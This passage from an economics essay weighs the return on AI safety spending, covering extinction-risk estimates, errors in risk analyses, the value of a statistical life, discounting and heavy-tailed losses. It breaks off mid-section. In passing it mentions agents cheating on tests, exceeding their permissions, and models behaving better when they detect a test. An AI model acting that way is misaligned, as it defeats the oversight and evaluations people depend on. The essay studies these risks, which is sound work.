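Other estimates fall both within and outside this range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with the AI researcher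 Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. If LeCun is right, spending on safeguards that protect only against this catastrophe has an ROI of −100%.

### What the disagreement does to the ratio

Imagine a worldwide safety programme that costs $2 billion a year. As a placeholder, put the loss from human extinction at $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. Spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the experts' 3% comes to about 3.9 in 10,000 a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.5 in 10,000. The programme's ROI then depends on whose risk estimate its backers use and how much of the risk they think it removes:

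| Share of the risk removed | ROI at the superforecasters' 0.38% | ROI at the experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98% | −80% |
| 10% | −76% | 95% |
| 50% | 22% | 876% |

If both groups believed the programme removed a tenth of the risk, the experts would pay for it and the superforecasters would not. But the benefit varies more with the programme's effect than with whose risk estimate is used. Moving from the superforecasters' estimate to the experts' multiplies the benefit by eight, while moving from the top row to the bottom row multiplies it by 50.

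A higher probability doesn't always mean a higher return, because the estimates can describe different events. The Delphi panel's 21.5% over five years comes to about 4.7% a year, more than a hundred times the tournament experts' figure. But that study counts losses as small as $100 billion as catastrophes. For a loss of that size, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk has an ROI of −76%, the same as in the superforecasters' column. For a $10 trillion loss, also in that category, the ROI is about 2,260%. An analyst therefore can't calculate a reliable ROI from the 21.5% without knowing how large a disaster the experts had in mind.

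### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Sometimes scientists can calculate a probability from theory, and for catastrophes the result is often reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number answers a narrower question than it seems to. It gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

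$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the reported figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

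Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is generous to the report. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also note that an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong surprisingly often. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1–2% of doses contain an error, although lives depend on them.

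Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of 1 in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower. By the same reasoning, doubts about an argument should reduce a probability close to 100%. They also argue that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. This is their answer to the objection that no analysis could ever be good enough because it might always contain a mistake.

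The physicist Adrian Kent had already examined a real case, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York State in 2000. Before it opened, some people feared that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into matter like themselves. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the rate of exploding stars to set upper limits on the danger. One group found that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

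Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the limits alone could not show that the collider was safe. The other group had written that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism. The head of a CERN panel that had studied the risk called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world population, although this is the usual way to calculate an expected loss.

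Kent stressed that 120 was the most the evidence allowed, not a forecast. The true risk might be exactly zero, and physicists generally found the theoretical case against strangelets convincing. An analyst who put the upper limit into an ROI formula as an estimate would therefore exaggerate the value of a safeguard. Kent also discusses the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said that scientists had put the chance of the first atomic bombs igniting the atmosphere or oceans at slightly under 3 in a million. That figure seems to have no calculation behind it, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton made it up.

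Later collider debates produced even smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

Allowing for error in a risk estimate can greatly change how much society should spend. If extinction costs the placeholder $100 trillion, a risk of 1 in a billion a year justifies spending at most $100,000 a year to remove it. The corrected risk of 1 in a million justifies up to $100 million a year. The correction hardly changes the Delphi study's 21.5%, because it adds only 1 in a million.

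Claims about safeguards can be wrong too. The $20 million safeguard avoids $25 million a year in expected losses if it works as described. If there is a 30% chance that it does nothing, the expected avoided loss falls to $17.5 million and the ROI falls from 25% to −12.5%. The ROI becomes negative once that chance exceeds 20%, which is a modest level of doubt for a safeguard against an AI failure that nobody has seen.

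### Harms that nobody has listed

Expert surveys and collider studies start with a disaster that someone has already identified. With AI, people may not have thought of some of the worst possibilities. This is a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a method for extending the list. It sorts events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows", and it aims to move events from the third group to the second before they happen.

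The model is an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. For its terrorism insurance programme, it describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the time of day and the direction of the wind, and asks insurers to estimate their losses. Nothing like it has ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in a repeating cycle:

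1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate the story's probability and the losses it would cause. They also revise their estimates as real events occur.
3. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for that type of risk and publishes it with the story.
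4. The agency writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

The mathematics behind this comes from insurance. In its simplest form, if *N*(*t*) catastrophes happen by time *t* and each causes a loss *Z*, the total loss is:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes times their average size. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero if there had been none, which would leave nothing for a safeguard to reduce. Suppose instead that underwriters consider two scenarios, one with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $20 billion, and another with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $500 billion. The expected loss is then $20 million plus $50 million, or $70 million a year.

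The total depends on how underwriters divide up the scenarios. An attack has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so underwriters must price the whole class of attacks it represents. These classes may overlap, in which case the total counts some attacks twice. Detail can also mislead underwriters. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely.

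Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and think pricing specific stories will restrain both exaggerated fear and complacency. That seems plausible for stories with an obvious weak link. But underwriters learn to price storms from past storms, and they would get no such feedback on the rarest AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

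The method may be most useful for assessing safeguards. Carpenter and colleagues favour stories with a point where a different action, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the disaster. An analyst could ask underwriters to price such a story twice, with and without a safeguard at that point, and use the difference as the avoided loss.

### How far a safeguard lowers the risk

For natural disasters, analysts can estimate the effect of prevention fairly well. The US National Institute of Building Sciences found that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 for every $1 spent, an ROI of 500%. The figure comes from models, but floods and storms recur, so analysts can check the models against records. They know roughly how often a river reaches a given height, and they can compare the damage to raised houses with that to unraised houses nearby.

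People still overlook these benefits, which may help explain why the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study rewarded relief but not preparedness. A family can see the relief cheque it gets after a flood, but it may never learn that a flood wall kept its street dry.

An averted AI catastrophe is even harder to detect, because there is no unprotected neighbour to compare with. The effect of spending is therefore the least measured part of the ratio, and published calculations usually assume it. Jones makes effectiveness a parameter of his model, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley assume that spending lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

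The Delphi study at least asked experts for the difference. They gave each risk a second set of probabilities, for a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new mitigation | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
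| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The reductions in the table are about 40% to 60% of the original risk, but they can't be used directly to calculate an ROI. Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and nobody estimated what the policies would cost. The description also specified that the efforts were cost-effective, so it would be circular to use the answers to prove that mitigation is worth its cost. The highest risks fell the most, but Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether those risks are easier to reduce or had more room to fall. They also didn't ask which measures would work.

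The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* came closer to what an ROI requires because it named the safeguards. It reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against users who try to bypass their safety rules, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

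In that scenario the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. An analyst who knew what the safeguards cost could calculate the cost per death avoided. But the estimate covers the whole package, so the analyst couldn't use it to decide whether to fund the screening or the protection of the models. The experts may also have underestimated how quickly the danger was growing. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025.

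### Small failures as evidence about large ones

Safety teams can also count events more common than catastrophes, such as incidents, near misses and bad behaviour in tests. Under the rule of three, it takes a long historical record to show that a failure is rare, but tests can supply many trials quickly. If a laboratory gives an AI agent 3,000 tasks and none goes wrong, the failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. That may still be too high for an agent in wide use, because at 10 million tasks a day it would allow almost 10,000 failures a day.

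A company can also use tests to compare agents. Suppose one agent cheats on 8% of its test tasks and another on 0.8%. If the company switched from the first to the second, it could reasonably hope for much less cheating of this kind, perhaps a tenth as much.

Its catastrophic risk might fall by nine-tenths, by a tenth or not at all, depending on how much of that risk comes from the same behaviour. Suppose the switch were the $20 million safeguard, which has to remove 40% of the total risk to break even. A 90% cut in cheating can do that only if such cheating causes at least 44% of the risk, and nobody has measured that share.

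Frequent small failures are good evidence about rare large ones when the large ones start as small ones and escalate. An analyst can then estimate the risk of a large failure by multiplying the number of small failures by the chance that one escalates. Suppose a company's agents exceed their permissions 50 times a year and 1 case in 50,000 turns into a disaster. The yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000, and a safeguard that halves the number of cases halves the risk if the cases it prevents were as likely to escalate as the rest. The company can count the cases, but it has to guess how often one would turn into a disaster.

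Near misses can warn of an unprecedented failure if people interpret them correctly. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle boosters on several flights that returned safely. Some engineers took the damage as a sign of danger, while managers came to see the safe returns as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it.

Small failures are poor evidence of the chance of a large one when the two have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken improving injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls, and a refinery can prevent falls without making an explosion less likely. Similarly, a developer could halve its chatbot's factual errors without changing the chance that someone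 uses the model to make a weapon. A more capable model may even make fewer everyday mistakes while being able to do more harm.

Incident counts can be misleading because a company that improves its monitoring will discover more incidents, so its count may rise even as its systems become safer. Test scores can overstate safety because a developer can train a model until it passes, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does in use.

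Researchers can make the link between a proxy and a disaster explicit, so that others can dispute it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of how much AI models help people with laboratory biology. Forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely. A safety team that assumed outbreak risk rises in proportion to the improvement would therefore considerably overstate how much its work lowers that risk. The link is still a judgement, but the evidence had some influence on it. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, and most came down slightly.

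### A return without a measured effect

Advocates sometimes claim a high return without estimating any effect. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called for a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. IFP put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year and estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan. IFP called this "an exceptional return on investment for US national security", on the grounds that the same money would buy only one F-35A fighter jet.

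IFP's case for the centre is reasonable. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and officials cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyberattack ability, the White House hurriedly set up a task force and financial officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends US infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP also reached its $84 million figure by adding up staff, computing and contract costs, and compared the total with spending at similar bodies. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on such a centre as the UK does, it would spend $850 million.

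All of this supports the cost estimate. The comparison with a fighter jet shows that $84 million is a small sum for the US government, but a small sum can still have a poor return. The benefit is hard to estimate because the centre would mostly produce information, which prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. A warning might go unread, or it might lead to a quick repair of vulnerable systems, and even after the repair it would be hard to say what damage had been prevented.

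IFP could have stated how much its proposed increase of about $69 million a year would need to lower the risk to pay for itself. If the failure would cost $50 billion, the increase breaks even by lowering the yearly risk by about 14 in 10,000. If the failure would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of about 0.7 in 10,000 is enough. A reader might well find the second figure believable, but IFP offers no estimate to compare it with.

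## Putting a money value on mass death and extinction

When an AI failure kills people, most of its cost is the money value that an analyst puts on their lives. The US government values a life at about $10 million, so the world's 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, 800 times the $100 trillion placeholder for human extinction. At that higher value, a $2 billion programme that removes 1% of the extinction risk that superforecasters estimate has an ROI of about 1,850% instead of −98%.

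### Where the $10 million comes from

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Economists estimate it mainly from wages. Suppose a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than a similar but safer job. If 10,000 workers take it, one of them will die on average, and together they receive $10 million for running the risk:

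$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{extra pay}}{\text{extra risk}} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

None of these workers has agreed to die for $10 million. They have accepted $1,000 for a risk that most of them will survive.

Economists can also look at what people pay for smoke alarms or bicycle helmets, or ask them in a survey what they would pay to make their own death slightly less likely. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

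Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines (EPA, 2024) use 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, with a mean of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. EPA acknowledges that the wage studies may contain large measurement errors and that people's attitudes to risk may have changed since.

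Other agencies use higher figures. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million and a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for changes in prices and incomes.

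Politics affects the figure too. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission struck down a 2024 policy that it described as "double-counting the lives of children" (CPSC 2026). Values also differ within health policy. HHS's VSL implies about $726,000 for a year of life in good health, but US analysts often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per healthy year. Shulman and Thornley regard that threshold as a relic of the 1990s with no particular justification.

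### From a small risk to a large one

Jones values protection against an AI catastrophe by multiplying $10 million, the value placed on one life, by a 1% risk of death. He concludes that the average American would pay $100,000 to avoid that risk. This is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000, but people could still afford it because the payment protects perhaps 40 more years of life and can be spread over many of them.

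The multiplication assumes that a 1% risk is worth exactly 100 times as much as a 1 in 10,000 risk. This can't stay true as risks get larger. Income limits a person's willingness to pay to avoid a risk, but it doesn't limit the compensation they might demand for accepting one, and for a large enough risk no sum may be enough.

A small model shows where the two come apart. Take a person with 40 years to live who spends $56,000 a year, the US average that Jones uses. Let *c* be their yearly spending as a multiple of today's, and suppose each year of life gives them utility of $5.5 - 1/c$, while death gives zero. (The formula has the same shape as the one in Jones's model, and 5.5 is the number that produces a VSL of about $10 million.) Today *c* is 1 and a year is worth 4.5. To remove a one-off risk of death *p*, the person would cut their spending until

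$$5.5 - \frac{1}{c} = (1-p) \times 4.5$$

To accept the same risk, they would need their spending to rise until

$$(1-p)\left(5.5 - \frac{1}{c}\right) = 4.5$$

The table gives the results in dollars a year for the rest of the person's life.

| One-off risk of death | VSL times risk, spread over 40 years | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,520 | $2,410 | $2,670 |
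| 10% | $25,200 | $17,400 | $56,000 |
| 50% | $126,000 | $38,800 | No sum is enough |

For a 1% risk of death, Jones's figure of $100,000 is close to the most this person would pay to avoid it, which is about $96,000 over their lifetime. At 10%, the VSL is a poor guide. Above about 18%, no amount of money would persuade them to accept the risk, because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being than the last and they may not survive to spend it. Other utility formulas would give a different threshold.

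The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept matters for AI because someone has to choose which to use. Willingness to pay seems the natural measure when a government is buying protection for its citizens. But if a company is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, those people could reasonably say that the company should have to offer them enough to accept it. For a 10% risk, using willingness to accept instead of willingness to pay more than triples the value of the harm.

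### When everyone faces the same risk at once

Workers in dangerous jobs mostly die one at a time. If each of 330 million Americans faces a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about 33,000 die, and the country's shops, hospitals and currency keep working for everyone else. A 1 in 10,000 chance that all Americans die together also means 33,000 expected deaths, but it almost certainly kills nobody, and if it does happen, the country is gone. At $10 million a life, an analyst would value removing either risk at the same $330 billion.

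*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) contrasts a lottery with the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If enough people play a lottery, someone eventually wins. But a collider might run forever without causing a disaster, because the tiny probability describes doubt about whether the laws of nature allow the dangerous particles to exist. Some AI risks may be similar, in that a training method is either sound or flawed for every system that uses it. Such a risk can have the same expected number of deaths as one that strikes at random, but there may be no regular deaths for a safeguard to reduce.

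EPA warns that using a VSL estimated for ordinary risks to value a different kind, such as catastrophic risks, may bias the result. It also reports no consensus on whether people value reducing a risk more or less when it is involuntary or outside their control, or by how much. Shulman and Thornley think the usual figure is probably too low for catastrophes. EPA and the UK Treasury have both at times recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think an engineered plague would be too.

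Multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths leaves out the other losses from a catastrophe. If 5 billion people died, the survivors would lose much of their medicine, farming and government, and no wage study includes the value of living in a society that still works. If everybody died, the losses would instead include languages, art, knowledge and the lives of everyone who might have been born later. An analyst can add a sum for such losses, but has little evidence for choosing it.

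### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, made an early attempt at the whole calculation in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner reached this figure by taking 6 billion deaths, doubling them to allow for future lives, and valuing each life at $50,000.

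Posner got that price by taking the VSL of a few million dollars that he accepted for ordinary risks and cutting it about a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million. Oddly, this can make a worse disaster count as a smaller loss. An asteroid 2 kilometres wide has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking in a given year and would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, he put the loss at $3 quadrillion. A 10-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone, but its yearly chance of striking is below 1 in a million, so his method puts the loss at only a fifth as much.

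Parson rejects all three of Posner's reasons for the cut:

- Posner notes that no study has measured how people value such tiny risks. Parson replies that at $5 million a life people would pay only a few dollars or less to avoid them, so economists could hardly measure it, and the lack of studies doesn't show that the value is lower.
- Posner argues that people ignore tiny risks. They often do, but they tend to overestimate the ones they dread or can't control.
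- Posner reasons that since the value of a life changes for very large risks, it might change for very small ones too. In standard theory it settles to a constant once the risk is below roughly 1 in 1,000.

The cut would also let an analyst lower the value placed on a danger by dividing it into smaller risks. Suppose an AI system could cause extinction in ten different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Their combined probability is 5 in a million, which Posner would value at the full price. If the analyst assessed them one at a time, their total value would be a hundredth of that.

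Posner's best-known case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Kent had criticised physicists for playing down its risk. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting that risk, then subtracted $500 million for a 1 in 10 million chance per year, over ten years, of destroying the Earth. This left a net loss of $100 million. Parson shows that the result changes easily with the probability and the VSL used. With one team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worth building. If Posner's probability is kept but a more conventional VSL is used, the cost of extinction is 40 to 100 times higher and the risk costs $20–50 billion.

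Posner sometimes added a sum for suffering. Reason magazine reported a talk in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That total was higher than the value he gave the entire human race in another calculation.

Parson still thinks Posner was right to call for more attention to these risks. The asteroid case doesn't depend on the odd price put on a life, because a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) only strengthens it. But for the collider, Parson expects people to decide based on how they weigh caution against the pursuit of knowledge, then use the numbers to justify the decision.

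### What discounting does

Governments usually value a future benefit at less than the same benefit today. One reason is that money spent now could have been invested instead, and another is that people prefer to have good things sooner. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, has a present value of:

$$\frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and suppose that a set of safeguards lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years, it is worth $646 billion today at a 7% discount rate. The table extends their calculation to later dates and lower rates.

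| Discount rate | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 50 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $646 billion | $43 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3% | $945 billion | $290 billion | $66 billion |
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | $472 billion | $175 billion |
| 1% | $1.15 trillion | $772 billion | $470 billion |

Over ten years, choosing a discount rate of 2% instead of 7% changes the present value of lives saved by less than a factor of two. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by much more, so people who expect dangerous AI within a decade can mostly ignore the dispute about discounting. Over a century, the lower rate makes the same lives worth about 120 times as much.

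The US government has changed its guidance on the discount rate twice since 2023. The 2003 version called for agencies to use both 7% and 3%. The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects after 2163, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. For an agency that moved from 2% to 7%, the change alone cut the value of preventing a catastrophe 50 years away by about 91%. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, recommends that agencies report results at several rates, which would at least let readers see how the choice of rate affects the results.

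Discounting seems harsh when the benefit is a life. At a 7% annual discount rate, saving one person today counts as much as saving 868 people a century from now. Economists can answer that they are discounting the money, because $1 invested at 7% would grow to $868 by then and could save more people. This argument works only if somebody can still buy the protection later, so it is a poor reason to delay a safeguard that has to be in place before a dangerous AI system is built.

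Rising incomes offset part of the discount, because richer people will pay more for safety. HHS assumes that the VSL grows by 1.117% a year, which triples it over a century. At a 7% discount rate, that growth raises the last figure in the top row from $1.5 billion to only about $4.4 billion.

### Whether to count people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that this is the main reason to prevent it. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10 million billion ($10^{16}$) future lives. Defenders of this view hold that most of those lives would be good and that a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. In 2007, Jason Matheny had also counted future lives when he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction,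 and he compared the result with the standards governments use for ordinary spending.

Future lives quickly dominate the calculation. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion would save 10 million of Bostrom's future lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those are worth $100 trillion, so the world should be willing to give up most of a year's output for a change in risk too small to detect.

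Ordinary discounting removes this result. Suppose 130 million people are born every year forever and each life is worth $10 million in the year it begins. At a 2% discount rate, all future births are worth $65 quadrillion today, less than the $80 quadrillion for people now alive. At 7% they are worth about $19 quadrillion. Posner's doubling is therefore roughly what a 2% rate would give, and future people dominate the calculation only if the rate is close to zero. Many philosophers think the rate should be that low, since they see no reason a person's life matters less because it comes later.

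The VSL measures what living people would pay to avoid dying. People who are never conceived don't die and have no wages to study, so valuing them at the same $10 million is a moral judgement that labour market data can't confirm.

Shulman and Thornley accept that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but argue that the case shouldn't rest on future generations. If the loss of future people is overwhelmingly bad, a tiny fall in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that took this seriously might build sealed colonies underground, pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this, but voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley therefore count only what present citizens would pay, and estimate that Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the American life-years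 saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Jones also leaves future generations out of his main calculation.

Future people still have a smaller role, because many citizens care about what happens after their deaths and a government can count what they would pay for that. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. Public opinion on this seems easy to change. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to imagine a much better future.

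Their argument is persuasive as advice to a democratic government. It shows only that voters won't pay very much for future people, not that future people matter less. A private foundation doesn't answer to voters, so it could accept Bostrom's reasoning and spend its own money accordingly.

### Saving a life for $5,000

Even people who care only about the present generation can object that a ratio above 1 proves little. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an October post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised Jones's case for spending far more. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A reader replied that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation.

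Comparing a safety programme with other ways of saving lives sets a much higher standard than putting a dollar value on each life. At $10 million a life, a programme costing $1 billion breaks even if it saves 100 lives in expectation, which it can do by lowering the risk of human extinction by 1 in 80 million. The same $1 billion could save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, and to match that the programme would have to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000.

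Shulman and Thornley's safeguards easily pass the first test but fail the second. They would cost up to $400 billion and, if they reduce risk by the assumed amount, save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. That is $80,000 per life, or 16 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. With the larger effect that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is still about three times GiveWell's.

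Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the VSL and mostly count their own citizens. This fairly describes how the US government works. If an agency turns down an AI safeguard, the money is likely to go to roads or air quality, where the government accepts spending more than $10 million to save a life, rather than to malaria nets. The answer is weaker as a moral defence, because it rests on the assumption that an American life should count for so much more than a foreign one.

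A better reply is that global health could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars at GiveWell's price, because the cheap opportunities would run out. About 5 million children under five die each year. Preventing all of those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $25 billion a year, and the real cost would rise steeply as the easiest cases were dealt with. This helps to justify a large government budget for AI safety, but it does little to justify a $1 million donation, since the same money could still save about 200 lives through global health with near-certainty. To prefer AI safety, the donor needs to believe either that the next $1 million lowers the risk by more than 1 in 40 million or that future generations deserve substantial weight.

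### Refusing to set a price

Some critics object to pricing extinction at all. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, called Posner's $600 trillion figure perhaps the greatest unintentional "reductio ad absurdum" of his school of legal economics, because it attached a dollar value to something that can't have one. People with quite different politics share this discomfort. A price suggests that anyone who pays it is entitled to cause the harm, but no payment could entitle someone to end humanity.

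Economists usually answer that every budget implies a price, whether or not anyone states it. Posner applied this idea to the roughly $4 million a year that the US was spending on the threat from asteroids. He had valued the loss from a 2-kilometre asteroid strike at $3 quadrillion, so the spending would roughly match the expected loss if the yearly probability of a strike were about 1 in 750 million. Astronomers' estimate was about 3,000 times higher, so he concluded that the budget was too small.

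In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would no longer put a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by its rules on soot and ozone. It considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Irfan reports that the agency will still consider the effects of its rules. But the costs to industry remain in dollars, and a benefit with no dollar figure is easy to leave out of the total. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Carrier Management (2026) that a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

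The economists' answer is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to name a price protects the victims. But we can infer a price from a budget only if we also know how much the spending reduces the risk. Parson criticizes Posner's test on these grounds, arguing that if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the outcome. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on AI safety and no more. If that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 1 in a billion, it saves eight, at $125 million each. The same budget could mean that the world values lives far below the official figure or far above it, and nobody has measured the effect well enough to say which.

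## When rare extremes dominate the average loss

An analyst who has set a price on each life still has to average over failures of very different sizes. For some kinds of loss, a few enormous cases account for most of the average. In some standard models, the average is infinite.

### How an average can be infinite

The usual model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest possible loss $\theta$, and the chance that a loss *X* exceeds some larger amount *x* is:

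$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tail exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. The average loss is $\alpha\theta/(\alpha-1)$ if the exponent is above 1, and infinite if it is 1 or less. With a smallest loss of $1 million:

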